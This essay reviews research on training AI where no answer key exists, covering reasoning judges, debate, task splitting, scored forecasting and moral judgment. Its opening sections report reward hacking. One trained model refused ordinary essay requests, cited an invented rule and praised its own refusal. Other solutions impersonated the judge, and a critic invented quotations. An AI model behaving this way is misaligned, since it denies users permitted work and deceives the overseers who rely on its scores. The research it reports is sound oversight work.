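An AI judge can give a mark straight away or write out its reasoning first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested which kind works better as a source of reward. They used ordinary user requests with no answer key, so they treated the marks of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. It marked about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller models as judges, some to predict only its marks and others to imitate its written reasoning as well. Each small judge supplied the rewards for training other models for up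 to 1,200 steps.

Every judge that gave scores without reasoning failed. Most of the models trained on such a judge's rewards eventually got the maximum score of 9 from it, while their scores from the large model rose for a time and then collapsed. Using a bigger judge only delayed the collapse, and rubrics written by the large model did not prevent it.

The large model gave rising marks to the models trained with reasoning judges, with the marks increasing slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when the researchers read the answers of one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped helping. Asked for an essay about personal habits, it refused, cited an invented rule against such essays, and added a passage praising its own refusal. The 100 answers they inspected consistently followed this pattern. The large model still gave high marks after the researchers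 rewrote its instructions to warn it about the pattern.

The trick also worked on a different judge, and by its scores alone the small Llama model looked like one of the best writers available. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, it scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but another model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time, reached 86.2% on them, also by relying on deceptive answers.

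Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict these failures. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model, a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave marks without reasoning scored 87.8, and a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Reasoning judges that had not been trained to imitate the large model's reasoning failed in the same way as the judges without reasoning. One plausible explanation is that imitation gave the small judge the large model's weaknesses, so any answer that the small judge wrongly scored highly was also wrongly scored highly by the large model.

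### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

As with a flawed verifier, random noise mostly slows learning, but the model can learn to exploit a bias, such as extra marks for length or self-praise. Doing better work may be the easiest way to score higher at first, but exploiting a bias may become easier once further improvement is hard.

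Testing a judge before training offers little protection, because training produces far more answers than the test covers. Liu's team checked its judges on 738 examples. If only one answer in 10,000 triggered a serious flaw, there would be a 93% chance that none of those examples revealed it. But a run of 1,200 steps with 1,024 answers each produces more than 1.2 million answers, so about 120 would trigger the flaw even before their high rewards made it more common. A judge that was very accurate in testing can therefore be useless on the answers the model ends up writing.

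The central difficulty with all of these rewards is that what the model learns changes the cases that the judge has to mark. In Hogarth's terms, this can turn a kind environment into a wicked one.

One response is to train the judge on answers from the model it will grade. Aggarwal and colleagues found that this worked better than training the judge on other models' answers or using a larger judge with no special training. However, they trained their judge on tasks with known answers, so the method still needs a verifier at that stage.

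### Debate

Another response is to help a weak judge. In debate, two strong models argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, which may be a person or a model. The hope is that the judge can recognise a mistake it could not have found alone when one of the models points it out.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. As the solver, the model wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. An answer key existed, but the team used it only to measure the results.

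Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Long before training ended, nearly every solution included text that impersonated the judge or another participant. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training with the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

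The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and mistakes, and the judge often believed them, though letting the solver reply helped. Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question is whether debate works in areas with no verifiable truth, where a persuasive argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one.

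Debate also needs a critic that can spot errors the judge would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of strong and weak models on code and logic puzzles. In three pairs, the critic made the judge 7 to 16 points better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong ones. In these pairs the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to repeat the criticism instead of checking it, and debate made no difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic no better than the judge would add little.

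People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two AI models. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging but not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Hearing from a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people deciding whether to accept a model's answer are usually in that position. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be chance.

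### Dividing the task

A developer can also split a hard question into smaller ones, have people or models judge the answers, and combine those judgments into a reward. This works only if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Debate similarly requires that checking one disputed step be easier than solving the problem.

Mathematics often meets this condition, because a single step of a proof has its own answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most of the evidence for step-by-step rewards comes from mathematics and code, and that open-ended work often has no such local answers. For example, the question of whether a pension reform will work can be divided into how people will save, when they will retire and what later governments will do, but answering each of these still requires a forecast. Even if the smaller questions were easier, somebody would still have to weigh the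 answers together. Bowkis and colleagues consider it unclear whether any of these schemes would work on hard-to-supervise research tasks.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) tested a version of this with people. Some of its 3,957 questions asked them to spot unsafe plans or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. An AI assistant split each question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was sure of and left the rest to the person. The accuracy of three-person groups rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions the AI model got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset the assistant had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, but it points to a serious problem for oversight, because people are most useful when they catch the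 model's mistakes.

### Two questions for any substitute

Research on human expertise suggests two questions about any score used in place of a verifier. The first, from Kahneman and Klein's condition of validity, is whether the score tracks the intended goal. The second, from Hogarth's comparison of learning and target settings, is whether it still does so on the cases where people will use the model. Those cases include answers the model writes after long training against the score, which may look nothing like the answers researchers tested the judge on.

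The table applies both questions to each method, with advice on a pension reform as the intended use.

| Reward | Where the score has tracked quality | What could happen with pension advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Medical questions, until the model exploits the judge or the gaps in the rubric | The model covers every expected topic and gets the forecast wrong |
| Reference answer | Questions with a sound reference and a strong judge | The model learns the opinions of whoever wrote the reference |
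| Hidden-answer game | Summaries and stories | Votes expose the adviser with missing pages, but not an error that all the advisers share |
| Reasoning judge | Fixed sets of answers, but not a model's answers after long training | The model learns to write whatever impresses the judge |
| Debate | Mathematics, code and logic, with a capable critic | The critic exposes a wrong figure, but the judge cannot settle a dispute about the future |
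| Divided task | Mathematical steps with answers of their own | The sums become reliable, but the forecasts do not |

Premise 5 is too strong. Models have become better at medical questions, summaries and stories without a verifier, and for stories, human readers confirmed the improvement. The premise holds up much better for hard-to-supervise tasks, where even the first question is difficult to answer. A bad pension forecast, for example, can look exactly like a good one for twenty years. By contrast, researchers could tell that debate worked because they had an answer key, and that Liu's Llama model was cheating because a refusal is obviously not an essay.

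## Policy judgment and scored forecasts

Premise 3, that policy lacks clean feedback, is true of the pension reform. But it is only partly true of most policy questions, because some of what an adviser has to get right will become clear within a year.

### The parts of one policy question

Suppose a city council is considering a congestion charge, which drivers would pay to enter the centre at busy times. The council wants to know how many cars will enter the centre next year. Cameras can count them, so in twelve months the council can score anybody's forecast.

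The council also needs to know how many cars the charge itself would keep away. Suppose 100,000 cars a day entered before the charge and 85,000 a year later. Some drivers may have stayed away because petrol became more expensive. If traffic fell by 5% in a similar city without a charge, about 5,000 of the 15,000 missing cars would probably have stayed away anyway, and the charge probably kept away the other 10,000. This estimate depends on how similar the two cities are, because nobody can observe the same city in the same year without the charge. If the council rejects the charge, nobody learns how much it would have reduced traffic there.

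The council then has to decide whether cleaner air and faster buses justify the burden on people such as a night cleaner who can't get to work without a car. It can't determine from traffic counts how to weigh those interests.

A good record of forecasting the yearly counts doesn't show skill at estimating the charge's effect. The council could get better feedback on that effect by randomly choosing which weeks to apply the charge. But such a trial would show only how drivers react from week to week, not whether people would sell their cars or move house if the charge were permanent.

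### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years recording what 284 political experts predicted and what then happened. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. They made about 28,000 forecasts. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives the number as more than 82,000, probably because it counts each of the three outcomes separately.

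The Brier score extends to such an answer by adding up the squared errors for the three outcomes. An expert who gives them 60%, 30% and 10% scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26 if the first one happens. Someone who knows nothing and gives each outcome a one-third chance scores 0.67 whatever happens.

Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. People without expertise did even worse, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, so knowledge of politics did help.

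Accuracy also varied with experts' style of thinking. Tetlock called experts hedgehogs if they explained most events with one big idea, and foxes if they drew on many smaller ideas and were readier to doubt them. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the forecasts of the best foxes explained 20% of the variance in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. The best foxes were nearly as accurate as simple extrapolation.

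Premise 1 predicts these results for people who seldom get clear feedback on their forecasts. An expert whose forecast failed could say that it would still come true, and usually nobody had written down a deadline.

### What changed when forecasters were scored

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the questions were about events more than a month but less than a year away. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. A minister is more likely to want to know whether tensions there are rising, but nobody could have scored answers to that question.

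The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the win to training in avoiding common errors, work in teams and prediction markets, elite teams of the best forecasters, and better formulas for combining forecasts. The training took less than an hour and, according to Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) in *Developing expert political judgment*, improved Brier scores by 6–11% compared with a control group, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. Practice also helped. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the best forecasters treated forecasting as a skill that needs deliberate practice, and they updated their forecasts often.

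The tournament shows that people can partly repair a poor learning environment by writing questions with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. Kahneman and Klein asked for regular cues as well as good feedback, and the short time limits probably helped make the cues more regular, because next year usually resembles this year more than 2040 will.

Feedback to individual forecasters explains only part of the success. Much of the team's advantage came from finding the best forecasters and combining their answers, which would have worked even if nobody had improved. But the project needed scores to find those people and to learn which training and formulas worked.

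### Training models on events that have already happened

A developer can train a model on scored forecasts without waiting for new events. The developer picks a past date and gives the model a question that was open at the time, along with news from before that date. One question was whether the US government would suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026, and the model saw only articles published by 15 January. The model gives a probability, and a formula scores it against what happened. The events have to come after the end of the model's pretraining data, or the model might remember them.

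In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast. They used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events, and 100,000 that a language model had written from news and other data. The reward was the negative Brier score.

The usual training procedure for mathematics caused trouble here, because dividing rewards by their spread within the group throws away the size of a mistake. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the model writes two answers, 10% and 0%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0, so the 0% answer wins by 0.01. If the event does happen, the errors are 0.81 and 1, so the 10% answer wins by 0.19. On average, the honest answer is better by

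(0.1 × 0.19) − (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.01.

After the division, however, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, no matter how close their scores were. The 0% answer is better nine times out of ten, so it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and training pushes the model towards false certainty.

One model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. It gave exactly zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, which was unlikely but obviously possible. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the team had to add penalties for both.

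The best version left out the division and combined seven forecasts for each question. It scored 0.190 on 1,265 new Polymarket questions (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market price, set by people betting on Polymarket, was still well ahead of both at 0.151.

Two later studies, both by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), used larger models. *Future-as-Label* trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions written by a program and tested it on 293 that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, which Tetlock co-authored, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 7,076 questions and tried five scoring formulas. The table gives the result for the Brier score.

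| Study | Test questions | Brier score before and after training | Calibration error before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025, 14 billion parameters | 1,265 | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, January 2026, 32 billion | 293 | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Turtel and colleagues, August 2026, 120 billion | 965 | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |

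The rows can't be compared with one another because the questions differ. The 32-billion-parameter model made the largest gain, but it began at 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. In the August study, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who gave every question that probability would have scored about 0.204. All three studies come largely from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells the method.

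Much of the improvement in August was in calibration, with calibration error falling by almost half. The model also got slightly better at predicting which events would happen. Among pairs of events where one happened and the other didn't, the untrained model gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72.5% of the time, and the trained model did so 75.1% of the time.

The Brier score and similar formulas favour honest probabilities only on average, and training uses a limited number of events. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that using these scores as rewards made calibration worse. They trained a model to estimate each team's chance of winning at different points in American football games. A team with an 80% chance still loses one game in five, and after each loss the reward favours a lower forecast, even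 though 80% was right. These noisy updates also damaged the model's written reasoning.

They remedied this by scoring the model against how often past teams had won from a similar position, and by stopping the reward from altering the reasoning. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way, without written reasoning, was as well calibrated as the betting market. In the August study, all five formulas reduced calibration error without this remedy, so the damage isn't inevitable. However, the main comparison had only one training run for each formula.

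The football remedy would be hard to use for policy. Football provides a huge number of similar positions, but a council considering a congestion charge may find only a few cities that have tried one, and each will differ in bus service, wages and the size of the charge.

### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

The most recent comparison is Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. Metaculus set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. For a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is

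100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* is the probability that the AI team gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the human team gave to it. If the people said 50% and the AI systems said 41%, the score is about −20. That was the AI team's average in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer.

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time, but that doesn't prove they are equal. In the spring, the margin of error ran from a human lead of almost five points to an AI lead of more than two. In the summer, four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual AI system.

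According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the two teams forecast 99 of the same questions. All of these questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, resolved within months. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the AI systems couldn't copy them.

Results on another test, ForecastBench, are more disputed. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still outperformed AI models. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

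Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, whereas they normally forecast and update as a team. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this debate. It also suspects that AI systems copy prices from betting markets. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms, and forecasters can see the current price or crowd forecast for each of these.

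In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated how much that price improved scores. The benchmark's own models scored 51.5 on its index without the price, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, less than the roughly 70.9 they would have got by repeating it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest to doing so were the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices and scored 75.6, and a system from the company Cassi AI, which scored 76.6.

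Together, the two tests suggest that the best AI systems are now roughly level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Premise 3 is therefore wrong about short-term prediction, which is one part of policy work. Short-term predictions have a verifier, since they can be scored against outcomes within a few weeks or months, and models have improved by training on those scores.

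It is less clear how much judgment this takes. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that people often use judgment in place of analysis they have no time to do. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take de Neufville a week. For a question about Ethiopia, one system read election results in Amharic from the election board's own documents. If AI caught up through this kind of research, it resembles the statistical formulas that beat Meehl's clinicians, and its advantage should shrink where there are few records to search.

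Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that fits this view. An AI system forecasting US interest-rate decisions did as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. A council usually has no such prices to use when it forecasts the effects of its congestion charge.

### Questions that no score reaches

Tetlock told the Long Now Foundation (2007) that "there are no control groups in history". Forecasters can try to get round this by making two conditional forecasts, one for traffic if the council adopts the charge and one for traffic if it doesn't. Only one will ever receive a score. Even if both are accurate, the difference between them may not be the effect of the charge. Suppose the council will adopt the charge only if petrol stays cheap, because voters would otherwise rebel. Cheap petrol also brings more cars into the city, so the forecast for "charge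 adopted" will include that extra traffic, and the charge will seem to reduce traffic less than it does.

Questions that take decades to resolve are hard to train on because a model can practise only on events that came after its pretraining data. In 2026, a model whose data ended in 2025 had about a year of events to practise on. To practise 20-year forecasts, it would need data that ended in 2006, which would mean giving up most of the text that makes current models capable. *Future-as-Label* used questions that resolved within days or weeks.

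Researchers can check whether people who make long-term forecasts are at least good at short-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did this for 169 superforecasters and subject experts who had forecast risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters had generally put the long-term risks lower than the experts did, and these results give no reason to prefer either group's long-term estimates.

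Rare disasters can make scores misleading. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing each year. One engineer estimates 1%, and another estimates 0.1%. In every year without a failure, the second engineer gets the better Brier score, 0.000001 against 0.0001. The dam has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of surviving 20 years, so the second engineer will probably have the better record over that period, even though that engineer's estimate was ten times too low.

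Forecasting research also tends to leave out such cases by design. The organisers of the IARPA tournament chose questions where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Both 2026 studies by Turtel's teams limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so training could not reward a model for distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

Somebody also has to choose the questions, and a forecasting tournament doesn't reward people for noticing that one is missing from its list. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's examples include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is easy to resolve and of little use to a government. For the congestion charge, every forecast of traffic in the centre could be excellent even if nobody asked whether drivers would take a new route past a primary school.

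Even when the question is well chosen, a forecast gives a decision maker only a probability, and de Neufville argues that people also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. In *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) suggest that the scores have a more practical use in making policy debates less polarised. Supporters and opponents of the charge could each forecast bus times, shop takings and traffic near schools before the council votes. They might still disagree about what matters, but each side would have to say in advance what it expected to happen.

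### Human advisers lack this feedback too

Without AI, a council would ask an official or consultant who works with the same poor feedback, so it would be unfair to reject AI advice for that reason alone.

AI systems probably make better short-term predictions than experts do. Tetlock's average expert barely beat guessing, while the best AI systems now roughly match forecasters chosen for their excellent records. Those results come from different questions in different decades, so they are only a rough guide. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) recorded AI and expert forecasts of the same six political events, which will eventually allow a more direct comparison, though six events are too few to settle much.

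An AI system's record is also easier to establish than a consultant's. A council can give the system hundreds of past questions in an afternoon, as long as they date from after its training cutoff, whereas a consultant may have advised on three charges in a career. Neither has a record on the effects of a policy that nobody has tried, so the council has to judge their arguments.

Human advisers have one advantage as a group, which is that they make different mistakes. If fifty councils each ask a different adviser about a congestion charge, some will adopt it and others will reject it, and researchers can compare the cities to learn what the charge does. If all fifty follow the same model's advice, they may all make the same mistake, and researchers will have no city that chose differently for comparison.

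## Ethical judgment, where no outcome settles the answer

Even with perfect forecasts, the council's members could disagree about whether the congestion charge was fair to the night cleaner. They could still disagree in twenty years, when they knew exactly how it had affected the air, the buses and the cleaner. Premise 3 treats policy and ethics alike, but feedback on policy is mostly late or muddled, while ethical judgments may get no feedback at all.

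In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) also contrasts ethics with long-term forecasting. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.) Researchers can at least grade a long-term forecaster on shorter-term questions, but in ethics, Carlsmith writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". People can see which moral views have spread, but that doesn't show which are right.

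### Knowing what people think, reasoning well and being right

Suppose the council asks an AI model about the night cleaner, and the model predicts that 60% of residents would call the charge fair. A survey could check that prediction, so a developer could train a model to predict moral opinion using surveys as something close to a verifier.

The model might also reason well. It might notice that no bus runs at four in the morning, point out that an exemption for night workers would cost little, and avoid contradicting itself. Experts can assess this reasoning, for example with a rubric. But the 60% could be wrong, and a careful argument can start from a bad assumption, so neither the survey nor the experts' marks would show whether the charge is fair.

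Researchers can also ask people to rate a model's moral advice against a human adviser's. High ratings would show that the advice persuades people or matches what they already think, but not that it is wise, because skilled flattery could earn high ratings too.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral answer right. Some think moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and others think the right answer is whatever people would endorse after ideal reflection. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that moral questions would be easier for AI if the second view were true, because one can verify what people would care about under given conditions. But nobody can put a person through ideal reflection and record the result, so a developer would lack a verifier on either view.

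### Testing the judgment of philosophers

If study and practice make people reliable about ethics, professional philosophers should be among the most reliable. Researchers can test part of this without knowing the right answers, by changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the philosophers' judgments change too.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran such a test in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save five. In the "switch" case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In the other case, someone stops the boxcar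 by pushing a person into its path or by pulling a lever that drops a person there. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

The order of the two cases made a large difference to how many people rated them the same:

| Pair of cases | Same rating, switch case first | Same rating, switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and switch | 46% | 70% |

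So at least a fifth of the participants seem to have judged the two actions morally equal or unequal depending on which one they read about first. These figures include both philosophers and non-philosophers, because the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the groups. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share rose from 26% to 56%, and among the other philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. The larger rise among specialists could be chance, since there were only 99 of them, but it gives no sign that specialising helps.

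Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the question described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the question described how many would die. Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

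Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half of the participants wait before answering and told them to consider other ways of describing the case. This roughly doubled the time they took but did not reduce these effects. Philosophers who already knew the puzzles, claimed expertise in them or said they had stable opinions were no less susceptible.

The participants might have been reasonable if, as the psychologist David Mandel has suggested, people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. But then the wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario each person read, where the answers moved closer to an even split.

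Some philosophers reply to this kind of research with the expertise defence, which holds that their training protects them from mistakes that ordinary people make. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. In their experiments, philosophers' intuitions were different but not better, because philosophers showed a bias about as large as other people's in the opposite direction. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the findings on order.

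These findings concern quick verdicts on artificial cases, and most philosophical work doesn't consist of these. Philosophers' views on general principles may also be more stable than their verdicts on cases. In an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order of the cases seemed to affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. After seeing the cases in one order, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% after the other. In the larger study, the shares were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance.

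Philosophers also seem to be good at assessing arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study in which philosophy graduate students were much better at weighing arguments and evidence than several other groups, including schoolteachers. In another study, philosophers did better than other people on simple mathematical problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

Premise 1 may explain this mixture. A philosopher who commits a fallacy in a seminar will probably be told within minutes, but no later event shows that a verdict on the trolley problem was wrong. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, this is fractionated expertise. The evidence supports expertise in argument but doesn't show whether anyone is an expert at reaching the right moral conclusion.

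### What might stand in for an outcome

Philosophers have other ways to test a moral view, the simplest of which is to check that it is consistent across cases. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill a dog for food but acceptable to kill a pig has to find a relevant difference or give up one of the judgments, though consistency alone doesn't determine which one.

Reflective equilibrium is a more elaborate method. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and proposes a principle to explain them, such as "maximise pleasure". If the principle implies that it is right to push someone in front of a boxcar, and that seems wrong, the person revises either the principle or the judgment, and continues until the two fit. Carlsmith regards this as typical of philosophy but acknowledges that people can end up in different places. For example, two people with the same starting values could extend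 them differently and disagree about whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments.

A view can also face criticism from people who want to find its faults. As in debate between AI models, a critic may notice an assumption that all the view's supporters share.

Aristotle's defence of slavery is a hard test of all these methods. In the fourth century BC he argued that some people lacked the ability to deliberate and were therefore slaves by nature, and that slavery benefited them as well as their masters. The view was fairly consistent, since it gave a reason for treating people differently and implied that enslaving anyone else was unjust. It also matched what most free Greeks already thought, so reflection on familiar cases would have tended to confirm it. He also answered critics who said that slavery rested only on force.

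The argument was still in use in 1550 and 1551, when the scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended the Spanish conquest of the Americas with it in a debate at Valladolid. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas opposed him before a panel of theologians and lawyers, which reached no clear verdict. Las Casas, the best-known critic of the conquest, had once recommended sending African slaves to the colonies, and came to regret it.

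Such a view could pass these tests partly because it depended on a false claim about what enslaved people could do, and partly because the people best placed to refute that claim had no part in the discussion. Both faults suggest improvements to the tests. Many moral arguments rest on facts that someone can check, so ethics gets more feedback than premise 3 implies. Criticism is also a weak test of a view when it comes only from people who benefit from that view.

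Neither improvement fully solves the problem. A person can know everything about how pigs suffer and still deny that it matters, and the pigs can't take part in the debate. Criticism eventually discredited Aristotle's argument, which suggests that criticism works, but slowly. But to count this as a success, people have to rely on their present moral judgment, which they have no independent way to check.

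A developer could fairly easily reward consistency in training by having a program present the trolley cases to a model in both orders and reward it for giving the same verdicts. This might reduce the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in people, but a model that approved of every action would also earn the full reward.

### A benchmark for moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) tries to measure how well models reason about moral problems, whatever they conclude. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user wonders whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children if it bent the reporting rules. An AI judge marks each model's written reasoning against the weighted criteria, as with the medical rubrics.

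For 30 of the dilemmas, the team asked experts to write strong arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which was not a significant difference. The benchmark therefore seems to measure the quality of reasoning rather than agreement with a favoured answer. That is fair to people who disagree, but a skilful argument for the wrong conclusion can score as well as one for the right conclusion.

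The 14 models tested satisfied, on average, about 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those for explaining how different moral considerations bear on one another. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a mistake about cause and effect. It missed the possibility that students who relied on the tutor would think less for themselves and then play worse in tournaments, which a chess club could check.

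Mathematics and programming scores did not predict moral reasoning scores, which is the result most relevant to premise 4. Moral reasoning scores had correlations between −0.245 and 0.216 with scores on four other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference. None of the four explained more than about 6% of the differences between models in moral reasoning.

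But with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.67, so the benchmark can't rule out a fairly strong connection. It also can't show what training on mathematics does to a given model, because the models differ in many other ways.

The length of the reasoning also makes the scores harder to interpret. In all five families where the researchers compared different sizes, a smaller model beat the largest one, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their steps and so mention more of the listed considerations. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five. For commercial models, they often had only summaries of the reasoning, which may have lowered some of those models' scores.

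These models date from 2025, and accounts of more recent progress in philosophy are largely informal. Bentham's Bulldog places current models above most undergraduates and somewhat below doctoral students. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the AI researcher known as davidad became more optimistic when successive models began to answer a set of questions about wisdom well. Each assessment depends on one person's idea of good philosophy, so it partly measures how far the models agree with that person. The assessments are evidence that models can impress thoughtful readers, which we would also expect if models had only learned to sound wise.

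### Learning ethics from human writing

A model may be able to learn ethics without verified answers, as children do. People have written a great deal about what is cruel, fair or dishonest, and a model learns much of that judgment in pretraining. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to pick up many human intuitions this way, and notes that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. If so, premise 5 fails for ordinary moral questions, where the difficulty is usually in applying widely shared values sensibly.

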